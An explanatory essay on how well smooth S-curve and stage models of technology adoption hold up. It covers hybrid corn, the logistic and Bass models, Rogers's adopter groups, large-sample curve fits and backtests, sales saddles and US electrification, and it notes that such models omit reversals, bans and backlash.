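# How well smooth stage models of technology adoption have held up

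## What stage models of adoption say

The diffusion of innovations is the spread of a new idea, tool or practice through a population over time. Sociologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied it systematically since the 1940s. Many of them describe it with a stage model, in which adoption passes through a fixed order of phases, from a few enthusiasts to nearly everyone. On a graph, the share of people who have adopted follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling.

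Stage models make two claims. The first is that adoption is monotone, meaning it never falls. The second is that the public, and eventually the state, come to accept a technology as more people use it. Both matter for forecasts of artificial intelligence, because a forecaster who simply extends the adoption curve upward assumes, without argument, that there will be no backlash, bans or reversals.

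### Hybrid corn

The research tradition began with hybrid corn, which Iowa farmers took up between the late 1920s and the early 1940s. Hybrid corn comes from crossing unlike parent plants, and it yields more than the open-pollinated varieties farmers grew before. The extra vigour lasts one generation, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the state's Agricultural Experiment Station then paid the sociologist Bryce Ryan to study how farmers had adopted it, hoping to speed the adoption of later farm innovations. Ryan sent his research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview farmers in two communities, Scranton and Grand Junction.

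In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers (2003) judges their 1943 paper the most influential diffusion study of all. Rogers was a rural sociologist who had done his doctoral research among Iowa farmers, and his textbook went through five editions from 1962 onward. Of the 259 farmers in the study, 10% had adopted hybrid seed by 1933 and 40% by 1936. By 1941 only two had not. Individuals moved more slowly than the curve suggests. The average farmer adopted the seed about nine years after first hearing of it, then took another three or four years to go from a trial plot of about an acre to planting all his corn with it. Farmers usually heard about the seed from salesmen, but neighbours did most to persuade them to adopt it. Rogers dates the take-off to 1935 and holds that after it "it would have been impossible to halt its further diffusion". That is a lot to infer from one crop, especially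 one that the federal government was promoting.

In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves, the standard mathematical form of the S, to data from states and crop districts. This let him summarize the differences among areas with three numbers, which he explained to a general scientific audience in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960). The origin is the date when hybrid corn reached 10% of an area's corn acreage, the slope is how fast that share rose, and the ceiling is the share at which it stopped rising. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached 10% in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia got there only after 1948, largely because nobody had yet bred good hybrids for the South.

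Profit explained most of the rest. Hybrids outyielded the old varieties by roughly 15 to 20% everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high, and farmers there switched faster. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid seed did not pay on poorer land and settled at 30 to 60% of the acreage. Griliches added that better hybrids or a better market for corn would shift such a ceiling.

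Profitability may not explain why farmers adopted hybrid corn. Sutch, in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, argues that hybrids had no unambiguous economic advantage as late as 1936. He credits early adoption to a sustained campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it while in office. He attributes later adoption to the droughts of the mid-1930s. If Sutch is right, government backing and bad weather helped produce the founding S-curve, though neither is visible in its smooth shape.

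### The logistic curve and a worked example

Let A(t) be the share that has adopted t years after some starting date, A₀ the share at the start, K the ceiling and r the growth rate. The logistic curve is then

A(t) = K / [1 + ((K − A₀) / A₀) × e^(−rt)]

The same curve follows from a rule about yearly change:

dA/dt = r × A × (1 − A/K)

New adoption depends on how many people already have the technology (A) and on the fraction of the ceiling K not yet reached (1 − A/K). Adoption is slow at first because there are few people to copy, and it slows again near the end because few people are left to persuade.

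With a ceiling of 100%, adoption of 10% at year 0 and a growth rate of 0.3 a year, the logistic formula becomes 100 / (1 + 9 × e^(−0.3t)). This gives adoption of about 33% at year 5, 69% at year 10 and 91% at year 15. Growth is fastest, at 7.5 percentage points a year, when adoption reaches 50% after a little more than seven years. It is only 2.7 points a year at the start and again when adoption reaches 90%.

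At a rate of 1.00 on the scale Griliches used for corn, adoption in an area rises from 12% to 88% in four years. At 0.3, the same rise takes about thirteen years. The Iowa farmers went from 10% to 40% in three years, a rate of about 0.6.

The ceiling deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Here is the example again beside a curve with the same start and the same growth rate but a ceiling of 50%:

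| Year | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 33% | 26% |
| 10 | 69% | 42% |
| 15 | 91% | 48% |

The two curves differ by less than half a point after one year and by 27 points after ten. A forecaster with only early figures can hardly tell them apart and has to set the ceiling some other way, often by assuming, without saying so, that everyone will eventually adopt.

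If A starts below K and r is positive, dA/dt is positive at every date, so adoption never falls. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) traces the idea behind the equation to models of epidemics, with each adopter "infecting" some of those who have not adopted yet. Adoption cannot fall because the equation has no equivalent of recovery, in which adopters would give up the technology.

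Woo and Magee also describe a rival explanation, in which people differ in how much they want the product, and each buys once its usefulness to them passes a personal threshold. As the product gets better or cheaper, it passes the thresholds of a few people, then of the many in the middle, then of the stragglers, which again produces an S. Some researchers prefer the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that grows fastest earlier and then slows more gradually. Woo and Magee limit the whole pattern to successful innovations, a condition that popular accounts tend to drop.

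In his introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with the logistic because it makes adoption rise simply as time passes. An appendix to his thesis had explored an alternative in which adoption depended directly on profitability, which changed as hybrids improved and their price fell. In that model, adoption can respond to shrinking profit, which the plain logistic does not allow.

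### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published the version that became standard for new consumer products. Let F be the share of all eventual buyers who have already bought. Then

dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

The term 1 − F is the share who have yet to buy, and p + qF is the chance that one of them buys in a given year. Bass called p the coefficient of innovation. It is the part of that chance that does not depend on earlier buyers and comes from advertising or a person's own judgement. He called q the coefficient of imitation, which measures how strongly the chance rises as more people own the product.

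Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.3. When 10% of eventual buyers have bought, each of the rest has a 4% chance of buying that year, with 1 point coming from p and 3 from imitation. Starting with no buyers, the product reaches about 11% of its market at year 5, 41% at year 10 and 77% at year 15. If p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic with growth rate q, and adoption can't start unless somebody has already adopted. The curve is no longer S-shaped if q is zero, and is steepest on the first day.

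The model counts first purchases, so yearly sales to new buyers rise and then fall. In this example they peak around year 11, but the share of people who have bought the product keeps growing after that. Falling sales are therefore not evidence that people are giving up the product.

### Rogers's groups and steps

An equation of this kind treats potential adopters as interchangeable. Rogers described how they differ by grouping them according to when they adopted. He divided the bell-shaped distribution of adoption dates at the mean, at one and two standard deviations before it, and at one standard deviation after it. This gives five groups: innovators (2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%).

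Rogers (1983) describes each group in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*. Innovators are venturesome and have the money to absorb a failure. Neighbours respect early adopters and check with them before trying anything new. The early majority deliberates before adopting. The late majority is sceptical and adopts out of economic necessity and peer pressure. Laggards look to the past, often because they cannot afford a mistake. The five shares add up to 100%, so the scheme has no group for people who never adopt, or who adopt and then stop.

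Rogers also divided the individual's decision into five steps. A person learns of the innovation (knowledge), forms a view of it (persuasion), chooses to adopt or reject it (decision), puts it to use (implementation), and then looks for reassurance about the choice (confirmation). Interviews with 148 Iowa farmers gave this sequence some support. Among those who had adopted a new weed spray, 73% gave different years for when they heard of it and when they decided, as did 63% of those who had adopted a new livestock feed. Rogers judged the evidence clearest for knowledge and decision, weaker for persuasion, and poor for implementation and confirmation.

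The weak spot matters because confirmation is the stage where people change their minds. Rogers called giving up an innovation after adopting it discontinuance, and he separated people who leave for something better from people who leave disappointed. His textbook, which did most to popularise the S-curve, also contains some of the best early evidence that discontinuance was common. One study of Ohio farmers found that 14% of innovators and early adopters had discontinued, compared with 40% of laggards. Another, in Wisconsin, found that roughly as many farmers dropped an innovation in a given year as took it up.

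Rogers blamed his field's neglect of failed innovations on what he called pro-innovation bias, the implication, seldom stated outright, that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without altering or rejecting it. He traced the bias partly to funding, since the agencies that promoted innovations often paid for the research, as the Iowa station had done with hybrid corn. He also traced it to method, because researchers can interview the adopters of a successful innovation but have little to study when one fails. Nobody fits an S-curve to a case like the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, where a two-year campaign persuaded 11 of 200 families to boil their drinking water.

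Rogers's best example is his own mistake about an Iowa farmer he interviewed in 1954. The farmer refused all agricultural chemicals because, he said, they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields, and Rogers scored him as a laggard. By 1983 regulators had banned DDT and several of the other chemicals popular in 1954, and the Department of Agriculture had begun to advise farmers on using fewer. Rogers conceded that by 1983 standards the man was a "superinnovator".

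### Two models with a dip

Some later models allow for setbacks. In *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), Geoffrey Moore, a consultant to technology companies, put a gap between Rogers's early adopters and early majority. Early adopters will buy an unfinished product to get a head start. The early majority wants a product that works and wants to hear that it works from similar customers. A new product doesn't have such customers yet, so sales stall. Moore's remedy is to win one narrow market completely and use it as a reference for the next. Some products never cross the chasm, but those that do reach the mainstream along Rogers's original curve.

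Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. Its five phases are a technology trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. The vertical axis shows expectations, so the curve can fall sharply while the number of users barely changes. In the trough, investors lose patience and weaker suppliers fail. The survivors' improved products then attract cautious customers, and mainstream adoption takes off.

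Both models add setbacks to the path of adoption, but the last phase of each is still mainstream use. Moore's allows a product to fail just before the mainstream, and Fenn's allows opinion to sour for a while. Neither has a phase in which a technology loses ground after reaching the mainstream, or in which a legislature bans it. Measuring how often real technologies follow either path requires large samples.

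### Four things a curve can track

People use "adoption" to mean at least four quantities, which need not move together. A sustained fall in any of them is a reversal.

Adoption is the share of people, firms, farms or countries that use a technology at all. A lasting decline in that share would count against a stage model, unless users moved to a better tool for the same job, as when pocket calculators replaced slide rules and a new S-curve began where the old one ended. If adoption levels off well below the expected ceiling, as it did for hybrid corn in western Kansas, the forecast was wrong but the S-shape still holds.

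Intensity of use is how much adopters use a technology. Griliches's corn curves track acreage, so they combine the number of farmers planting hybrids with the share of each farm planted with them, whereas Ryan and Gross counted farmers. The difference matters when a farmer takes three or four years to go from one acre of hybrids to all of them. It would matter more when use declines, because a farmer who cut back from every field to a single acre would still count as an adopter. Only a measure of intensity would show that decline, which contradicts the model.

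A sustained fall in approval, meaning what people tell surveys they think of a technology, would undermine stage models if adoption held steady or rose at the same time. The hype cycle is harder to test this way because it predicts a slump. Its time axis has no fixed scale, so a defender can call any loss of favour a trough and predict a later recovery. A fair test needs a date by which opinion should have recovered. Gartner's charts include something similar, an estimate of how many years each technology will take to reach the plateau.

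Permission is what laws, regulators, courts and local authorities allow. It changes abruptly, because one vote can change it for a whole country overnight. The contrary evidence here is a ban, a moratorium or a tighter licence on something that people could previously use more freely. Rogers's 2003 edition describes a law that was withdrawn, though that law required people to use something. In 1974 the United States required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the driver and front passenger had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress reversed the rule after about a year. The same edition shows that restrictions can spread like any other innovation. By 2002 some 2,400 American cities had adopted ordinances against smoking in public places.

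### From use to acceptance

Growing use of a technology shows that society accepts it only if three other things are true: users approve of it; their approval spreads to non-users, including anyone it harms; and legislators, regulators and courts follow public approval. Adoption figures don't show that any of these is true. Employees use the e-mail system that management chose and may have little or no say in the choice. Rogers's late majority adopts out of necessity and peer pressure. People in either group can use a technology every day and still vote for a candidate who promises to restrict it.

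The field's vocabulary makes it easy to miss the step from use to approval. Rogers defines adoption as a decision to use an innovation fully, believing that no available alternative is better, so his definition includes both intensity of use and approval. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, a later bulletin on their survey, used "acceptance" for taking up the seed, and Griliches called the slope of his acreage curve the rate of acceptance, though they were measuring what farmers planted.

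Rogers's 1983 edition describes a contrary case, in which a product spread first and the resulting harm then turned opinion, and later the rules, against its sellers. In the 1950s and 1960s, multinational companies drew on diffusion research to advertise bottle feeding to poor parents in developing countries. Many parents switched, and many of their babies fell ill with diarrhoea and malnutrition. By the late 1970s, religious and student groups were protesting and lawsuits had begun. The World Health Organization came out against bottle feeding, some governments banned public advertising of the products, and others forced companies to stop promoting them to new mothers in hospital wards.

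Researchers studying hybrid corn had no reason to look for such a sequence. The Iowa farmer who paid for the seed also harvested the extra bushels, could test it on one acre before risking the rest, and did not need a vote or a licence to plant it.

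## How well the curves fit large samples of technologies

Hybrid corn was a favourable case. The best evidence that smooth curves also describe other technologies comes from Wagenvoort's (2026) Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. A single curve fitted to the histories of 120 technologies accounts for 93% of the variation in their growth paths. The collection runs from twelfth-century monasteries and American canals to heart transplants, cash machines and telephone subscriptions, and includes Ryan and Gross's Iowa corn growers.

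### One curve for 120 technologies

Wagenvoort and three co-authors used the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists had used to describe growth. With A for adoption, K for the ceiling and r for the initial growth rate, the rule is

dA/dt = r × A × (1 − (A/K)^β)

The exponent β sets the curve's shape. When β is 1 the curve is logistic, and yearly additions peak when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Wagenvoort sets β at 2/3 for every technology, so growth slows earlier. At 10% of the ceiling, a logistic technology still grows at 90% of its initial percentage rate, while one on Wagenvoort's curve grows at 78%. Yearly additions on Wagenvoort's curve peak at about 46% of the ceiling, and the final approach to the ceiling takes longer. As β shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the Gompertz curve, where additions peak at 37% of the ceiling.

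Wagenvoort estimated a ceiling, a speed and a date for each technology, then stretched and shifted the histories until all three matched. Plotted this way, the 120 histories lie close to a single line, which accounts for 93% of the variation.

The result is only about the curve's shape, and it holds, as Wagenvoort puts it, "at least in hindsight", because the ceiling, speed and date are estimated separately for each technology from its complete history. A close fit is also weak evidence for this curve in particular, since the logistic and the Gompertz fit almost equally well.

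The evidence for β = 2/3 is mixed. When Wagenvoort let each technology have its own β, just over half of the estimates were above 1, which means those technologies grew fastest after the halfway point. He attributes much of the spread to short, noisy series, since simulated technologies that all shared a β of 2/3 produced a similar one. But one of his tests favoured a value of about 0.35, another 1.28 and a third 2/3, and he calls his choice of 2/3 a "pragmatic compromise". In a seminar on what looks like an earlier stage of the work, with 47 technologies, his co-author Farmer reported results for the Gompertz curve instead. The histories are consistent with a family of lopsided S-curves, but they aren't enough to determine which one is right.

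Newer technologies in the sample grew faster. The starting year of a series explains about half of the variation in growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Wagenvoort warns that selection may produce this pattern, because a slow technology introduced in 1990 would not yet be near its ceiling and so could not be in the sample.

### Forecasts from the first 5%

The thesis's backtests are a more demanding test of the curves than fits to complete histories. A backtest makes a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then compares it with what happened. Wagenvoort cut off each history when the technology had reached 5% of its eventual ceiling. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had the required five data points by then.

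Wagenvoort used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of plausible ceilings, speeds and dates and gives more weight to those that match the data. This produces a range of possible futures, and the middle value is the forecast. He scored the forecast at the dates when the technology actually reached 10% of its ceiling, 25%, and so on. The score is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, so forecasts of twice and half the true figure both score 0.69. He then took the median score across technologies.

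Wagenvoort sums up the result by calling the forecasts from 5% typically accurate to within a factor of two. The scores he reports are worse than that. Converted from logarithms back into ratios, the typical miss was:

| Actual level, as a share of the ceiling | Wagenvoort's curve | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
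| 50% | 2.8 times | 3.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 2.4 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |

A score of 1 means a ratio of about 2.7, not the 100% error that the description seems to imply. The typical forecast for the date when a technology actually reached half its ceiling was either 18% or 139% of that ceiling, and half of the technologies had larger errors. A factor of two is about right for forecasts made at 10% of the ceiling. The typical error was a factor of about 1.8 for forecasts made at 25% and 1.4 for those made at 50%.

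A technology at 5% of its ceiling has a twentyfold rise ahead of it, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.8 is still somewhat informative. In Wagenvoort's simulations, ordinary curve fitting tended to put the ceiling too low, and this bias could persist even after 30% of the curve had been observed. He also made forecasts for simulated technologies that followed his own curve exactly, apart from random noise. Beyond about 15% of the ceiling, forecast errors were larger for real technologies than for simulated ones. He takes this as a sign that none of the three curves fully captures real adoption.

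The Gompertz curve had smaller average errors than Wagenvoort's when forecasts started from 10% or more of the ceiling, but Gompertz forecasts from 5% were typically only about half the true figure. Wagenvoort prefers his own curve because it has little bias at 5% and gives more realistic ranges. Too many technologies still ended up above the top of those ranges, so he widened them by an amount fitted to the same 120 technologies. Refitting that amount with each technology left out in turn changed little.

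The Bass model did much worse, with forecasts that were too low and ranges that were badly off. But the comparison was uneven, because Wagenvoort fixed the ratio of imitation to innovation at 14 for every product, so that the Bass curve would peak at the same point as his own, and kept the starting assumptions he had designed for his own curve. He draws no strong conclusion about the Bass model, and the test doesn't support one.

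The method assumes that the ceiling lies above the latest observed level, which limits what the backtest can reveal about reversals. Apart from random noise, the method cannot forecast a fall. Its prior also puts the most likely ceiling at 36 times the latest observed level.

The second is that nobody knows at the time that a technology is at 5% of its ceiling. A product that 5% of households own may spread to all of them or stall at 6%. If it stalls, Wagenvoort's method would later record it as having been at 83% of its ceiling. The forecasts from 5% therefore cover only technologies that still had most of their growth to come.

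Forecast ranges are very wide where the future is still open. Wagenvoort's 90% range for world solar power in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, compared with total electricity generation of 31 in 2024. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a working-paper version of the chapter, gives a range of 18 to 290. The top of the first range is 36 times the bottom, while the top of the second is 16 times the bottom, so apparently modest changes to the analysis matter a good deal. For nuclear power, Wagenvoort's forecast from 1974 was more than four times too high for 2024, though the true figure still fell within the lower tail of the range.

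### How the sample was made

Wagenvoort started with 1,362 series on 339 technologies, from academic databases, government reports and industry publications. This is how he reduced them to 120:

| Step | Series left | Technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1,362 | 339 |
| Cut off periods of decline | 1,362 | 339 |
| Require at least 10 data points | 958 | 290 |
| Require growth beyond 80% of the fitted ceiling | 668 | 216 |
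| Require 5 data points below 35% of the ceiling | 457 | 155 |
| Keep one series per technology | 155 | 155 |
| Drop series with poor data or no clear ceiling | 121 | 121 |
| Drop one of two near-identical series | 120 | 120 |

The first cut matters most for a study of reversals. It removed more than a tenth of all the data points, though no entire series. A statistical test found a date when growth turned into decline in 306 series. Wagenvoort checked these by eye and restored data in 80 of them, where the drop looked like noise around the ceiling. By his criteria, between 226 and 306 of the raw series, or 17% to 22%, contained a sustained fall. That is a high share for a collection that he describes as leaning towards successful technologies.

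Many of these falls don't count against stage models. Wagenvoort trimmed them because better substitutes often displace mature technologies, and he wanted to model only the rise. The series for sailing-ship tonnage stops in 1889 and the one for telegraphs in 1942, and in both cases users moved to something better.

But the rule treats technologies that people replaced and technologies that they turned against the same way. The series for nuclear electricity, measured as a share of the world's useful energy, stops in 2002, although the underlying data continue to 2024 and the share has fallen from about 4.5% to about 3%. The series for American cigarette consumption per person stops in 1967, close to its peak, and the one for DDT production stops in 1965, before the bans. All three count among the 120 successes, with their years of decline left out.

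Japanese cane sugar is the oddest case. Consumption was about 15 kilograms a person before the Second World War, collapsed under wartime shortages and rationing, and returned to its old level by the mid-1950s. Later in the century it began a long decline. Wagenvoort removed the pre-war years and the last part of the decline, and treated diffusion as starting after the war. The remaining series, from 1945 to 2002, looks like the spread of a new product, though it begins with consumption recovering to its pre-war level.

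The requirement of growth beyond 80% of the ceiling is less strict than it sounds, because the ceiling is wherever the fitted curve levels off, whether or not anyone expected it there. Nuclear power counts as a nearly complete S-curve because its share of useful energy stopped rising at about 4.5%, even though forecasters in the 1970s expected it to become a dominant source. Because the test accepts any ceiling, forecasters can't use it to determine whether most people will end up using a technology.

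Keeping one series per technology also hides failures in individual countries. When several countries had data on the same technology, Wagenvoort chose only among series that had passed the earlier tests, favouring world totals and then longer, more detailed series. A technology that spread in one country and was banned in another can therefore appear only as the series from the country where it spread. Herbicide-tolerant maize, a genetically modified crop, appears only as an American series.

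In the next-to-last step, Wagenvoort dropped 34 series, partly by rule and partly by eye. Some, such as high-speed rail and satellite launches, showed no sign of levelling off. Others moved too erratically for the model, which assumes "smooth, monotone diffusion": hospital beds and cheques jumped suddenly, while cobalt and nickel fluctuated. Removing series that break that assumption is reasonable for estimating the shape of a typical S-curve, but it means the sample cannot be used to test how often technologies follow one.

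Wagenvoort writes that his findings apply only to technologies whose diffusion an S-curve describes well, and that "S-curve diffusion is therefore an assumption of our model". The same condition is easy to miss in the abstract, where the method applies to "any technology that follows an S-curve".

As a robustness check, he restored the series he had dropped in the last two steps, which gave 154 usable technologies. His curve still generally had lower errors than its rivals, and its ranges needed about the same widening. Changing the minimum number of data points to 8 or 12, or the 80% threshold to 70% or 90%, also made little difference. These checks show that the result does not depend on his judgement about individual series, but none of them restores the declines. The larger set includes some technologies that had not clearly levelled off, but its series had already been trimmed.

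### Counting use as well as users

Of Wagenvoort's 120 series, 42 are shares, such as the share of households with a dishwasher, and 78 are absolute amounts, such as tonnes of cement. The case for a ceiling is weaker for the absolute amounts, because a share cannot exceed 100% but nothing comparable limits how much cement a country pours or how many calls its people make.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) examined about 115 technologies in over 150 countries across 200 years. It found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. It also found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person. The gap between countries narrowed by an average of 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

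A later model by Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, suggests why the curve should lack a ceiling. In their model, better versions of each technology keep appearing. When the technology first reaches a country, producers have few versions to use and each new one raises productivity a lot, so use climbs steeply. Those gains shrink as more versions become available, but the newest version keeps improving and the economy keeps growing, so use settles into steady growth. On a logarithmic scale, the path rises steeply and then bends into a gentler upward line, where an S-curve would go flat.

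Wagenvoort ran into the same problem with energy. World demand for energy has grown by about 2% a year for a century. When he forecast gas and hydropower output in terawatt-hours 30 years ahead, actual output rose above the top of his ranges because the model had a fixed ceiling. Gas and hydropower's shares of total energy changed little over the same years, so a forecaster who measured shares would have thought both technologies were mature, even though their output was still growing.

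Comin and Mestieri applied their model to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They summarized each technology's history in a country with two numbers. The adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country, shifts the curve sideways. The intensity of use shifts it up or down. On average, a technology took 42 years to arrive, and non-Western countries used it 47% as intensively as Western ones.

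Over 200 years, adoption lags shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so countries converged on this measure. Gaps in intensity of use widened, however, and are larger for recent technologies than for those invented two centuries ago. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these trends in adoption and use account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries since 1820, and that intensity accounts for most of the effect in the twentieth century.

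More recent data show lags continuing to shorten. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) cover 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. They find that the average lag fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000.

Technologies are thus reaching more countries, and faster, but their arrival is a poor guide to how much people then use them. A rising count of adopting countries is therefore weak evidence that the world has accepted a technology. However, Comin and Mestieri's method can't show a country's use declining, because it estimates a single intensity for a technology's whole history in that country. A country that embraced a technology and then cut back would look much like one that had always used it moderately.

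Comin and Mestieri's model allows for politics through a technology-specific tax, which represents everything that holds down the use of one technology in particular, including interest groups that persuade governments to limit it. They take no position on how much of the gap comes from such limits and how much from other causes, such as a lack of roads for cars or of credit to buy machines.

### Saddles in the sales of new products

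Marketing researchers, who work with shorter histories and yearly sales figures, find that dips are common even among successful products. They use the term "saddle" for a deep fall in sales after take-off followed by a recovery to the old peak.

Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, summarize two earlier US studies. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) found a saddle in up to half of 32 consumer electronics products. They required sales to fall at least 20% from the peak, or 10% under a looser rule, stay down for at least two years, and then pass the old peak. Golder and Tellis (2004) required only two consecutive years of sales below an earlier peak, and found this in 96% of 23 products. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since the second requires neither a minimum drop nor a recovery.

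Chandrasekaran and Tellis looked for saddles in the sales of 10 products in 19 countries, 190 possible combinations. They dated the start of a saddle to the first year of a fall in sales that lasted at least two years and reached at least 10%. They found 148 such starts. On average, the fall began nine years after take-off, when 30% of households or people had the product. Sales were down 29% at the lowest point, and the saddle lasted eight years.

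The number of users can keep growing while sales fall, as it does late in the Bass model. But eight years is a long time for a company that has just built factories to meet growing demand, and long enough for commentators to declare a product finished.

Ownership of a product falls only when the households that give it up outnumber those that buy it for the first time, so it can keep rising while sales drop. Suppose 30% of households own a dishwasher and another 5% buy their first one this year. If sales then drop by 29%, about 3.5% of households still buy their first one in the worst year. If a dishwasher lasts twelve years, about 2.5% of households lose theirs each year while ownership is near 30%, so ownership would rise even if none of them bought a replacement.

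Sales figures can suggest a drop in use that isn't happening, and they can also fail to show a real one. If a household buys a dishwasher and stops using it, the only effect on sales is that the household doesn't buy a replacement years later. Use of services is easier to track because a cancelled subscription lowers the count immediately.

The studies also favor successful products. Chandrasekaran and Tellis included only products that had taken off, partly to exclude outright flops. Their definition of a saddle includes a recovery, but their rule for identifying its start can't distinguish a saddle from a lasting decline, because the two look the same for the first few years. The statistical model they used also allows for some products that never regain their peak.

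### Testing the chasm and the hype cycle

Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested possible causes of saddles, including the chasm that Geoffrey Moore placed between early adopters and the mainstream. They reasoned that if the chasm is real, a product should stall at a similar level of ownership in every country. So for each country, they calculated the average ownership level at which the product had stalled in the other countries, then tested whether a saddle became more likely as the country approached that level.

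It did for information and entertainment products, but recessions better explained the timing for kitchen and laundry appliances. German dishwasher sales, for example, peaked in 1973 and fell in 1974 as the economy contracted. Advances in technology mattered for both groups, which fits the idea that buyers wait when they expect something better soon.

This partly supports Moore. The test shows that electronic products tend to stall at similar points in different countries, but any cause tied to the level of ownership could produce that pattern, including a shortage of households that can afford the product at its current price. The average saddle also began later than Moore's gap, at 30% ownership rather than after the first 16% of adopters. That average covers appliances as well as electronics, and the boundary may differ by product, but many of these products had apparently won over part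 of the mainstream before sales fell.

The hype cycle has less evidence behind it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's reports on technologies for the sequence of peak, disappointment and recovery. They found inconsistencies in the reports and proposed studying hype within existing models of technology life cycles, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model.

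Saddles do not supply the missing evidence for a trough of disillusionment, because a saddle is a fall in sales and the trough is a fall in expectations. A recession can cause a saddle while people still think well of the product. A proper test would follow a large group of technologies from their first appearance, including those that disappeared, and would measure expectations separately from sales. It would also count the technologies that fell into a trough and stayed there, since they matter most to anyone inclined to treat a slump as a stage on the way to general use.

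## Electricity

Electricity is one of the most favourable cases for the smooth model, because nearly every American household now has it and almost nobody gives it up by choice. The table below compares the share of US homes with electric service with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 100% and passes through the figures for 1920 and 1930. The shares come from the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*, except for the 1899 figure, which comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David.

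| Year | All homes | Logistic curve | Non-farm homes | Farm homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 3% | 3% | – | – |
| 1907 | 8% | 8% | – | – |
| 1912 | 16% | 15% | – | – |
| 1920 | 35% | 35% | 47% | 2% |
| 1930 | 68% | 68% | 85% | 10% |
| 1935 | 68% | 81% | 84% | 13% |
| 1940 | 79% | 90% | 91% | 33% |
| 1950 | 94% | 97% | 97% | 78% |
| 1956 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96% |

The curve fits adoption remarkably well up to 1930, with a growth rate of 0.14 a year, but a forecast made from it that year would have been badly wrong for the next decade. Adoption stalled from 1930 to 1935 and fell slightly among non-farm homes. It reached 79% in 1940, about six years later than the curve predicted, and nearly four million fewer homes had electricity than the curve implied. Most households without electricity in the 1940 census used kerosene or gasoline lamps, according to IEEE REACH's *Electric Light Teacher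 Background* (2018).

The Depression is the obvious cause, since it cut incomes and nearly stopped house building. Even so, the average residential customer's electricity use kept rising, from 547 kilowatt-hours in 1930 to 952 in 1940.

By 1956 the curve matches the record again, so the 1930 forecast was excellent for the long run but a poor guide to how many power stations to build in the meantime. It also depended on a lucky choice of ceiling. Farm homes were a little over a fifth of the total in 1930. If every other home had been connected while farms stayed at 10%, the national share would have levelled off at about 80%, and the figures up to 1930 did not rule that out.

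### Getting power to the farms

Farmers could not copy a neighbour's electric light if no power line came near them. Private power companies decided where to build lines after estimating the profit from each farm. They served farms along the main roads out of town and those that would buy a lot of power, such as irrigated land in California and large dairy and poultry businesses. Elsewhere they seldom built more than a mile or two beyond the town limits. The Marathon County Historical Society's *Bringing Electricity To The Farm* describes the result in Wisconsin, where about 25% of farms had electricity in 1930. Farms near a cheese factory could often connect to its line if they could afford to. Remote farms could only buy a "light plant" that ran on gasoline or wind.

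In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money for rural power lines. Its officials expected power companies to borrow, but most borrowers were cooperatives that farmers set up and owned. By 1939 there were more than 400 cooperatives. The agency also toured the countryside demonstrating electric lights and cookers, and farmers could apply at these events for loans to wire their houses.

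The share of farm homes with electricity rose by 2 percentage points between 1930 and 1935 and by 20 points in the next five years. The agency's estimates, which count farms instead of homes, show the same abrupt acceleration. In January 1935, 743,954 farms, about one in nine, had service from a power station. Some six and a half years later, 2,126,150 did, about a third of all farms, according to a press report in Utah Digital Newspapers.

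Farm connections rose with the agency's budget. The agency connected 225,000 farms in 1939, when it had $140 million, and about 175,000 in all its earlier years combined, when it had $40 million a year. A newspaper reported these figures in 1940, under the headline *25 Per Cent of Farms Have Electric Service*, as Congress was cutting the budget back to $40 million.

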